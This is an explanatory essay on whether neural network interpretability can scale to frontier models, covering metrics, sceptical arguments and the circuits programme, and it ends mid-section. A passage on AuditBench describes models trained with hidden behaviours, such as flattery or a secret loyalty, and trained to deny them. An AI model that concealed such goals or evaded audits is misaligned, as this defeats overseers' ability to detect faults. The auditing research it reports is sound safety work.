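# Predictions that neural network interpretability would never scale to frontier models

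## What interpretability is and what reaching frontier scale would mean

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained machine-learning model, as opposed to what the model outputs. Its main subject today is the neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots, image recognisers and protein-structure predictors. Engineers design a network's training process, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so nobody writes the procedure the network follows. Researchers have disagreed for about two decades over whether people can recover that procedure. Some have predicted that they never will for frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, while others have predicted success within a few years.

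Judging those predictions takes some vocabulary, partly because "success" and "scale" have meant several different things to the people making them.

### Inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing every negative total with zero. The new numbers go on to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the final outputs are good, and after that the weights stay fixed.

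A neuron is a hidden unit of the network that outputs a single number. The numbers that a part of the network produces for a given input are its activations. A different sentence produces different activations from the same weights. A language model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. Each layer produces a new list of activations for every token.

A single neuron often represents more than one thing. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, give the example of a neuron that activates for images of cats and also for images of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, though Sharkey, Chughtai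 and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition.

Researchers usually look for features as directions in a layer's activations. In a layer with only two neurons, for example, each input corresponds to a point on a plane, and the property "this text is French" might correspond to a movement up and to the right, which involves both neurons. Real layers have thousands of neurons, but the idea is the same. A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to find such directions without labels. It learns to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary.

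Simpler tools are available to someone who already knows which property they care about. Atticus Geiger describes two in a talk titled *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property, such as a text's language, from the model's activations. It is trained on activations recorded at one layer for many texts, each labelled with its language. Steering changes the activations while the model runs. For example, subtracting the average activation over calm texts from the average over angry texts, then adding the difference as the model writes, makes the output angrier. A working probe shows only that the information is present at that layer, while steering adds some evidence that the added direction affects behaviour.

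### Explaining a decision and explaining a mechanism

Interpretability is older than language models, and much of the earlier work is called explainable AI. Sharkey and colleagues trace three threads in its history. In one, researchers built models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees. In another, they tried to explain why larger networks made particular decisions, typically by producing attributions, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For example, image classifiers have learned to identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, and an attribution that highlights the fingers in one photograph is a useful warning.

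Mechanistic interpretability, the remaining thread, is the study of how a network solves a whole class of problems. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Researchers took it apart and found that it used Fourier transforms, in effect handling numbers as waves. People wouldn't do the sums that way, and a list of which input digits mattered for one sum would not have revealed the method. Researchers in this field break a network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

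There are two views of the goal of interpretability. Bereska and Gavves aim to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as knowing enough about a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. A fairly incomplete account of a network could be enough for a practical goal but fall far short of pseudocode, and much of the disagreement over scaling comes from this difference.

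### Four meanings of "scales"

The claim that interpretability scales may mean that a method runs on a frontier model (running), that it accounts for most of what the model computes (coverage), that it beats simpler methods at a practical task (usefulness), or that people can rely on it to find problems or to show that there are none (reliability).

Whether a method can run on a frontier model is the easiest to check, since one published result is enough. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4. But the method takes a lot of compute. Sharkey and colleagues note that the usual approach needs a separate network for every layer, typically with more parameters than the layer itself, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach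 the same error. The frontier also keeps advancing. By December 2026 the models under discussion were Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, both of which appear in Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement of plans from Anthropic's interpretability team.

Coverage is harder, and most of the misleading numbers in the field are about coverage. The basic measure is the fraction of variance explained. Rebuild each activation from the explanation, take the average squared error, and compare it with the error of always guessing the average activation:

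$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{squared error of guessing the mean}}$$

On this measure, guessing the mean scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* to grade a method in which one language model describes an activation in English and a second rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The method scored 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models, including Opus 4.6.

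A high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. A dictionary with an entry for every possible activation would rebuild all of them perfectly and explain nothing, which is why Gao and colleagues treat reconstruction as only one measure among several. Some of the early runs by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues degenerated into garbled text while variance explained went up. A high score can also hide a serious omission, because the score weights the parts of an activation by their size, which is a poor guide to their effect on what the model does next.

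### Effective compute

The usual remedy is to run the model on ordinary text, replace the true activations at one layer with the reconstructed ones, let the later layers run on those, and measure how much the loss rises. Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better.

A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 lowers the probability the model gives the right token (a geometric average) from about 22% to 14%. A rise from 4.5 to 5.0 lowers it from 1.1% to 0.7%. Both rises cut the probability by 39% and look identical on a linear chart of loss. Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is a lot worse, because the lost half-point is harder to win back.

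That cost comes from scaling laws, the empirical curves that relate a language model's loss $L$ to its training compute $C$, the amount of calculation spent on training it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fitted a power law, $L \propto C^{-f}$, with $f$ about 0.054. A survey of later work in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that nearly all studies get about 0.05 when they fit this simple form. Turn the formula round with $f = 0.05$ and compute goes as $L^{-20}$. Small changes in loss then stand for very large changes in compute:

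- From 1.5 to 2.0, the damaged model performs like one trained with $(2.0/1.5)^{20}$, or about 315 times, less compute.
- From 4.5 to 5.0, the factor is $(5.0/4.5)^{20}$, or about 8.

This measure, called effective compute, is the training compute a normal model would need to perform as well as the original does when the explanation replaces one of its parts. The substitution loses more than 99% of the model's effective compute in the first case and about 88% in the second. The intuition is that a poor model can improve with little extra compute by learning common words and phrases, whereas a good model has already learned these and gains its last half-point from a very large stock of rarer knowledge and skill. Even if an explanation missed nearly all of that stock, the model could still predict most tokens tolerably well.

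The exact factors are uncertain. With the exponent of 0.054, they become about 206 and 7. Many fits also include a floor, a loss that no amount of compute can get below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the law as $L = L_\infty + AC^{-\alpha}$ and warns that it is a local empirical fit whose slope differs between regimes. With invented values of 1.0 for the floor and 0.2 for $\alpha$, the rise from 1.5 to 2.0 would double the part of the loss above the floor and correspond to a 32-fold cut in compute, while the rise from 4.5 to 5.0 would correspond to a 2-fold cut. The first factor is still larger, but the gap is much smaller. A trustworthy figure needs a scaling curve for the same family of models, which developers tend to have but outsiders mostly lack.

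Gao and colleagues substituted their dictionary into GPT-4 at one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network, and the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Bushnaq pointed out that studying how features interact means substituting at several layers at once, which may degrade the model further. Bushnaq also guessed that most dictionaries of the time kept 1% to 10% of performance, or less.

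Readers of the field's papers could easily have missed this, because many papers reported a friendlier number called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{substituted}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zeroed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{zeroed}}$ is the loss after replacing the activations with zeros. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that a language model's layers read from and add to, so zeroing it erases nearly everything the model has computed so far. The model's predictions become close to random, which makes the denominator very large. One reply to Bushnaq's post gives plausible values: original loss 2, substituted loss 3, zeroed loss 13. Loss recovered is then 1 − 1/11, or 91%. By the power law above, the same substitution cuts effective compute by a factor of $(3/2)^{20}$, about 3,300. Any small model with a loss of 3 would also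 score 91%, without explaining anything about the better model. For the GPT-4 dictionary, loss recovered was 98.2%, compared with 10% by effective compute.

### Usefulness and reliability

A method with a good effective-compute figure is still worth using only if it beats the alternatives, which are strong. Geiger points out that someone who wants a model to sound angry or speak French can prompt it or briefly fine-tune it on suitable text, so steering has to work better than both. He also argues that if a person can say what a dictionary feature should detect, the examples that define the feature are enough to train a probe, and the probe will work better. If he is right, dictionaries should be useful only when nobody knows in advance what to look for.

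The test, then, is whether a method beats a baseline on a practical downstream task, such as catching harmful requests. Coverage doesn't predict the result very well. Of the three models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, Opus 4.6 had the lowest variance explained throughout training, yet its explanations did best on four of five tests of whether they carried useful information. Differences between the models make this comparison less clear. Teams have been shifting their work accordingly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes a turn at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly, and Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic a year later.

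Reliability concerns what people may conclude when a method finds something, and especially when it finds nothing. The standard measure is the detection rate on known problems. Researchers plant faults in some models, give the models to an auditor who does not know what the faults are, and count how many the auditor finds. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. The auditor was an AI agent that questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

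The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it had only a chat window. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied text openings for the target to complete, raised this to 58.0%. It is a black-box method, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods, which use activations or weights, did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but sparse autoencoders added little anywhere, and steering the models towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%.

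I would not carry these figures over to frontier models without care.

Lindsey expects black-box methods to weaken as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so white-box tools, which lost to black-box methods on Llama 3.3, could beat them on a newer model. Some planted faults are also easier to detect than others. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model's written reasoning mentions its planted bias and how often a black-box audit finds that bias. A model that hid its fault well would presumably be among the hardest to catch. And since every AuditBench model has a planted fault, the benchmark cannot show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one.

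Finding a problem is therefore very different from ruling one out. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who is optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little." Investigators can check a reported problem by looking for the behaviour, but when a method finds nothing, they have nothing to check, and the value of that result depends entirely on how often the method misses problems.

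### One dictionary, four answers

Suppose a laboratory trains a dictionary of 20 million entries on one middle layer of its newest model and tests the dictionary in all four ways. The numbers are invented but plausible.

| Standard | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running | Train the dictionary and read a random sample of entries | Training finishes and most entries in the sample make sense |
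| Coverage | Variance explained, and loss after substitution | 0.85; loss rises from 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Usefulness | Catch harmful requests, with one false alarm per hundred harmless ones | Dictionary features catch 88%; a probe on the same activations catches 94% |
| Reliability | Audit 50 models with planted faults and 50 clean ones | Finds 30 of the 50 faults; wrongly flags 2 clean models |

The dictionary runs on a frontier model, but its measured coverage depends on the metric. It explains 85% of the variance. Replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction raises the loss from 1.5 to 1.7, which amounts to recovering 98% of the loss if zeroing the layer would push it to 12. By the power law relating loss to compute, the same increase leaves about 8% of the effective compute, because $(1.7/1.5)^{20}$ is roughly 12. That is far below a pass mark of half the effective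 compute.

It also fails on usefulness, at least for this job, because the probe takes less compute and detects more. The result might be reversed in a search for a fault that nobody had thought to label.

The auditor is more informative when it flags a model than when it finds nothing. If one model in ten has a fault of this kind, a flag raises the chance of a real fault from 10% to about 63%, which is well worth investigating. Finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4.4%, which is some reassurance but not enough for the kind of certification an aircraft needs. Even these figures assume that natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

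### Judging a forecast

An optimist and a sceptic could both describe that dictionary accurately and each conclude that they had been right. Most predictions about interpretability have this problem. A forecast that evidence can settle needs a claim, a threshold and a date. "Interpretability will scale" has only a vague claim. "By the end of 2027 a dictionary substituted into one layer of a frontier model will keep half of its effective compute" has all three, so people who otherwise disagree could agree on whether it came true. Geiger similarly asks researchers in the field to state in advance what success at a task would look like, and to hold themselves to it.

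Each forecast gets one of four verdicts. It is borne out if the evidence meets its threshold by its date, and refuted if the evidence goes against it. It is unresolved if the claim is clear but its date has not come or nobody has run the deciding test. It is too vague to judge if reasonable people could not agree on what evidence would settle it. Some forecasts resolve early. For example, an event in 2026 would bear out a forecast that it would happen by 2028 and refute a forecast that it wouldn't happen before then.

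A single success would refute a prediction that interpretability will never scale to frontier models, but no number of failures can confirm it, because a later attempt could still succeed. Under these rules, a clear prediction of "never" can at best remain unresolved, however badly the optimists have done so far. A prediction that interpretability will "eventually" scale can come true but can't be refuted. Sceptics therefore have to name a date if they want credit for being right, as do optimists who are willing to be wrong.

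The verdict also depends on which standard the forecaster had in mind. If "interpretability will never scale to frontier models" means that the methods won't run on them, the GPT-4 dictionary refuted it in June 2024. If it means that the methods won't cover most of the model, it is unresolved, because 10% of the effective compute at one layer falls far short of that, but no one has proved that a later method can't do better. When a forecaster's own words point to one reading, the forecast should be judged on that reading. Forecasts that a network will never be "truly" or "really" understood are harder, because the adverb lets the forecaster reject any success. Unless the surrounding text ties it to something measurable, the forecast is too vague to judge.

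## The claim that deep networks are opaque by nature

The belief that neural networks are opaque by nature is older than the language models people now apply it to. Its usual sources are a statistics paper from 2001 and several papers on explainable AI and neuroscience from 2016 to 2019. Most of the researchers who wrote them were criticizing the methods of their day or advising people on which models to deploy, and hardly any predicted that nobody would ever understand a large network. But some of their arguments apply more broadly, and critics of mechanistic interpretability still use them.

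### Advice on which models to deploy

The statistician Breiman (2001) described a conflict between accuracy and simplicity in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. He gave the decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave the random forest, which grows 50 or 100 trees on varied versions of the data and combines their votes, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. On a letter-recognition dataset, the single tree misclassified 12.4% of the test cases and the forest 3.4%. He placed neural networks among the accurate but uninterpretable models.

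His advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why." Using records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 measurements each, he trained a random forest to predict who would survive. For each tree, he shuffled one measurement at a time among the patients it had not been trained on and counted the extra mistakes. Two measurements stood out, and either one alone gave an error rate of 14.3%. Logistic regression, a simple model that doctors told his colleagues they could interpret, gave a less reliable account of the disease. Two different measurements appeared most important in it, but a regression on just those two was wrong 22.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing that everybody survives (20.6%).

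Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gave nearly the opposite advice. She called it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly for tabular data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that uses more than 130 factors and that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. She proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well.

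Breiman and Rudin disagree less than they seem to, because whether an interpretable model can match an opaque one depends on the data. In Breiman's results, the random forest barely beat the decision tree on diabetes records (24.2% error against 25.3%) but beat it easily on letter recognition. Language is much more like letter recognition, and no interpretable model comes close to a frontier language model at writing code or prose, so Rudin's rule doesn't apply to those models. Neither author predicted how much researchers could eventually learn by studying a network's internals.

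### Complaints about methods

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objected that researchers were using the word "interpretability" in several senses without saying which. A model might be transparent because a person could work through the whole calculation, which he called simulatability, or because each part has an intuitive meaning, which he called decomposability. An explanation produced afterwards might be useful even if the model isn't transparent in either sense. He noted that a linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also noted that people aren't transparent in any of these senses, and thought that some arguments against black boxes would "preclude any model that could match or surpass our abilities on complex tasks".

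In an experiment published the following year, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard methods for studying brains to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The experiment used an exact simulation of all 3,510 transistors running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. One of the methods was lesioning, which means destroying a part to see what stops working. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped some games but not others. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong could be mistaken for one specialized for that game, but each transistor does something simple, like helping to add two bits.

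Perfect data and unlimited experiments produced nothing close to the account of the chip that electrical engineering students learn. Since that account exists, the methods must have been at fault. The result is quite good evidence that a system can look opaque when studied with the popular tools and still have a clear explanation, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson a sceptic might want to draw. The comparison is limited because people designed the chip in modules, while nobody designed the inside of a neural network.

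### Forecasts of impossibility

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, came closer to a forecast. They observed that engineers can write the code that trains an image recogniser in under 100 lines and fully understand it, but cannot say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. They suspected that a short account of the trained network might not exist. But they also wrote that "it may thus eventually be possible to meaningfully understand a network trained on ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs. They added that it may instead be impossible, in which case researchers should look for a proof. They recommended that neuroscientists study how brains learn, because learning rules are probably simpler than what they produce.

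The only outright claim of impossibility in this group is in Yampolskiy's *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its two "impossibility results" are that advanced AIs could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations that AIs could give. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) similarly limits unexplainability to certain decisions, for which it is impossible to give an explanation that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible".

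Practical uses don't require 100% accuracy. An engineer could find and fix a hidden fault in a frontier model with an explanation that is 80% accurate for most decisions and useless for a few. So Yampolskiy's claim could be true even if interpretability succeeds on running, coverage, usefulness and reliability. To refute it, someone would need an exact, comprehensible explanation of every decision an advanced AI makes. Nobody has one, and the claim has no deadline, so it remains unresolved.

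### A trained network is too big for a short account

The incompressibility argument is the most serious of the arguments for permanent opacity. Lillicrap and Kording gave the fullest version, which goes roughly like this:

1. To understand a system, people need a description that is short enough to grasp and work with.
2. A network that does complex tasks well has stored a great deal of information about the world, and most of that information has no shorter form.
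3. A description that leaves the information out no longer does the task.

If all three are true, no description of such a network is both short enough to understand and complete enough to work.

They illustrate this with two games. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without ever losing, even though 255,168 different games are possible. Nobody has a comparable list for Go, because any short list would leave out many other rules that together account for much of a strong player's skill. Everyday knowledge is similar. Adults know that balloons are rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones in it, but no principle generates these facts. They also reported that nobody could readily compress an ImageNet classifier below about 100,000 parameters, and that even the compressed versions made no sense to a human reader.

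Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, updated the argument for language models. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so a paragraph-long explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. They say that if someone found one, it would suggest that the model had never needed to be so large. They quote the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising pedestrians, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". They add that compression loses the unusual cases, where much of the danger lies.

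The weakest step in the argument is requiring a short description of the whole model at once. Nobody can hold a large company's accounts in their head, but an auditor can still trace a suspicious payment. In Lipton's terms, the argument shows that people can't simulate a frontier model, but not that they can't decompose it. A dictionary of 16 million entries, like the one OpenAI trained on GPT-4, is useless as a summary but might work well as a reference. The one-paragraph limit is also a bit unfair, because "Why did the model refuse this request?" may have a one-paragraph answer even if "What does the model know?" doesn't.

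The claim about stored information is true of facts but less clearly true of procedures. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reply that a network which performs well on new inputs must have found regularities in its training data, and that regularities make compression possible. A network trained on random data can memorise it but has nothing to generalise. So a model might look up a million unrelated facts through one mechanism that people could describe briefly. Whether real models work that way is an empirical question that researchers had not settled when Lillicrap and Kording wrote.

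Their point about the long tail has held up much better. It fits the result for the GPT-4 dictionary, which kept only 10% of the model's effective compute, as one would expect if it captured common patterns and missed a lot of the rarer ones. As a prediction about coverage it is therefore doing well so far, though it remains unresolved, because later methods may capture more of the tail. (The work on dictionary features was itself a bet that extraction would become a matter of engineering.)

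The argument matters less for the other standards. It never stopped anyone from running a method on a large model. It has little bearing on usefulness when the task involves a common pattern, such as recognising harmful requests. On reliability, it casts much more doubt on whether a method can rule out faults than on whether it can find them.

### An explanation can fit the answers and miss the reasons

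Rudin's case against explaining black boxes starts from the claim that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agreed with the model everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Users generally don't know which cases an explanation gets wrong. One that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and a defendant in court has no way to tell whether theirs is one of them.

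Rudin's more serious objection is that an explanation can match a model's outputs perfectly without reflecting how the model produces them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. An explanation based on race could agree with the model nearly every time and still give the defendant a false account of how it works. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

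The standard example for neural networks is the saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an image that most affect the classifier's answer. Rudin shows that the maps for one photograph of a dog look essentially the same whether they are presented as evidence for a Siberian husky or for a transverse flute. The maps show which parts of the image matter, but not how the network uses them.

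Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a classifier's weights with random numbers and drawing the maps again. Random weights contain nothing that the network learned, so a map of what it had learned should lose its structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that maps can remain visually plausible after the randomisation, and Hendrycks and Hiscott describe maps that barely changed. A likely reason is that saliency maps tend to trace edges, as Rudin notes, and the edges are in the photograph whatever the weights are, so a map can look sensible without showing what the network learned.

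One reply is that imperfect explanations still catch real errors. Rudin herself mentions a medical network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, a label for the type of machine, and says that even an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed the problem. The more important reply is that mechanistic interpretability researchers require an explanation to do more than match a network's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's intermediate activations. The race-based account of COMPAS would fail that test. Researchers can also change a part of the network and check whether the explanation correctly predicts what happens, which nobody could do with a defendant's risk score.

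### Convincing explanations of untrained networks

Looking inside doesn't remove the problem, however. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The mistake was running a very large number of tests without correcting for the number. A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time will give about 50 when run on 1,000 spots.

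The AI version of the salmon is a network with random weights. The researchers randomised the weights of BERT, an older language model, and recorded its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews. At the usual level of significance, several patterns of activation correlated with whether the review was positive. The usual correction for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations, but a probe also predicted sentiment better than chance, even though the randomised network had learned nothing.

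The proposed remedy is to stop comparing with chance and compare with random networks instead. Run the same method on the trained network and on $B$ randomised copies, then compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

A trained network that beats all 100 copies has a $p$ of about 0.01, and beating 20 out of 20 is enough to get below the conventional 0.05.

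Some well-known kinds of result look weaker under this test. Sentiment probes on every layer of the trained BERT comfortably beat random guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable. Another experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's initial word representations alone explained about 45% of the variance, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers scored clearly higher than the random ones, so there the probe had found something learned in training.

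BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. But the words of a review already carry its sentiment, and random layers scramble that information without destroying it, so a probe can still read it. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network computed the sentiment.

Probes are perhaps easy to criticize, since nobody in the field takes a probe alone as proof of what a model uses, but the paper also lists work in which sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal tests gave plausible results on random networks. It attributes many of these failures to evidence that often fits several incompatible explanations equally well. For example, let an input $X$ be 0 or 1, let two components $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and let the output be 1 if either copy is 1. The network still works without $B$, so $A$ looks like the mechanism, but deleting $A$ instead makes $B$ look like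 the mechanism. A researcher who tries only one of these deletions may confidently report only half of the mechanism. Forcing $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0 makes the output 1, which rules out an explanation containing only $B$.

Breiman had described a related problem in 2001. He trained one small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions, all with about the same error and each giving a different picture of the data.

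Somebody knew which experiment to run on the toy network, but finding the interventions that separate rival explanations in a large model is an open research problem. Still, I don't see an argument for permanent opacity here, and the researchers don't offer one. They recommend controls, most of them easy to run, and think that people can apply them to large models. Their results most undermine the weakest standard, which is that a method runs on a frontier model and returns sensible-looking features. A method that meets it has shown very little if it also returns such features on random weights. Tests of usefulness are more robust, but the paper warns that a practical benchmark without a random baseline can also produce "dead salmons", or spurious findings. For tests of reliability, the lesson is that false alarms on clean models matter.

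### Predicting the whole from the parts

Hendrycks and Hiscott also make an argument from complex systems. Large networks consist of huge numbers of components with weak, nonlinear connections, like the atmosphere or the brain. Scientists who study such systems don't work up from the smallest parts. Meteorologists don't track molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. They conclude that researchers who try to understand AI through neurons and circuits are working at the wrong level. As evidence, they cite neurons that seemed to have one role but turned out to have several, saliency maps that changed little under randomisation, and a pattern in one BERT neuron that vanished when researchers switched datasets.

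A more pessimistic version of this claim circulated in 2022. It relies on computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to learn what some systems will do is to run them. Ecosystems seem to be like this. According to this argument, an advanced AI acting in the world would be part of a similarly complex system, so studying its internals won't reveal how it will behave in new situations, at least not in the time available.

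The irreducibility argument fails if it is meant to rule out all prediction. Nobody can foresee a strong chess engine's moves without running it, but anyone who knows that it searches for winning positions can predict that it will beat them. Safety questions are often similarly coarse, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test or pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. A fact about the model's internals might answer them without anyone having to simulate the world. Irreducibility also comes in degrees. Simplified models work much better in chemistry than in ecology, and nobody has proved that neural networks are as hard to simplify as ecosystems.

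The comparison with weather and brains is also not quite fair, because researchers can read every weight in a network, repeat an experiment exactly, and alter any activation. For this reason, Lillicrap and Kording, who were not optimists, thought that understanding an ImageNet network must be far easier than understanding a brain.

Lillicrap and Kording's argument also counts against the top-down approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. Temperature and pressure summarise a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and keep no lasting trace of their past. Brain cells may each be unique, with memories going back to birth, so Lillicrap and Kording doubted that any compact middle-level description of a brain would work on complex tasks. If the analogy with physics fails for brains, it's not obvious why it should hold for language models, whose neurons also differ from one another after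 training. Someone who accepts both sceptical arguments should therefore expect the top-down approach to struggle as well.

Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering and expect it to do well. Researchers using this method look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons, then strengthen or suppress those patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that it has already made models more honest and harder to attack. Since representation engineering also studies what happens inside a model, their disagreement with mechanistic interpretability is over the unit of analysis. That distinction is blurry, because the directions that sparse autoencoders find are also spread over many neurons.

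They write that "we should assume it will not work out", which is advice about where to put money and effort, and they don't claim that it can't. Their statement that the returns so far were "roughly nonexistent" is about usefulness up to May 2025 and can be checked against the practical record. The complex-systems argument, much like the incompressibility argument, implies that explanations built from small parts will stay incomplete. The argument is strongest on reliability, because a certificate of safety has to hold in situations that nobody has tried. Neither version gives a date or a measurable threshold, so neither can be judged right or wrong yet.

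### The assumption that people could understand it

All of these arguments leave out the possibility that an explanation exists and is short enough, but uses ideas that no human can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use sets to describe the problem. Let $C_M$ be the concepts that a machine uses and $C_H$ the concepts that people understand. Given time and a good teacher, people might learn some of the concepts that are in $C_M$ but not in $C_H$. They might never learn others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. If a model's behaviour depends heavily on alien concepts, interpretability has a limit that better tools won't raise.

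Mechanistic interpretability therefore rests on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form replaces "everything" with "most". They don't argue that either form is true or define the complexity class, and they ask complexity theorists and philosophers to formalise the conjecture and then prove it. They say a convincing disproof should make researchers in the field consider working on something else.

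That seems too strong for some of the field's goals. A probe that catches harmful requests works whether or not anyone can put into words what it detects. An auditor can find one understandable fault even if the model also has many concepts that people can't understand. Coverage requires the weak principle, if coverage means that people understand most of what the model does. Ruling out faults requires something close to the strong principle, since a fault might involve a concept that no auditor could recognise.

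Yampolskiy's claim that people would not understand some of an advanced AI's explanations comes close to denying the strong principle but is compatible with the weak one. There is little evidence for or against either principle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reconstructed most of the variance in Claude's activations from English descriptions, which would be surprising if the model thought mostly in untranslatable ideas. Alien concepts, if the model has any, would be in the remaining variance, which may matter more than its size suggests.

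## The 2020 circuits programme and the problem of superposition

Chris Olah's team at OpenAI made one of the first systematic attempts to interpret a trained network, spending thousands of hours on individual neurons in image classifiers, mostly InceptionV1. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) noted in *Zoom In* that most interpretability work looked for a simple explanation of a whole network. They wanted to study single neurons and even single weights, much as biologists study cells. This approach partly avoids the incompressibility argument.

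### Three speculative claims

The programme rested on three claims about neural networks:

- Features are the basic units of a network. They correspond to directions in a layer's activations, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation.
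- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. Olah and colleagues called this universality.

Olah and colleagues called all three of their claims speculative and borrowed the format from Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the other, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might also prove wrong.

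### How a curve detector works

InceptionV1 has a family of neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron prefers one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. They get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The network applies the same weights at every position in the image, so the connection between one early detector and one later detector is a single 5-by-5 grid of numbers.

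Take the later neuron that responds to an arch, the shape of the top of a circle:

1. The early arch detectors respond wherever a short stretch of the image bends like an arch.
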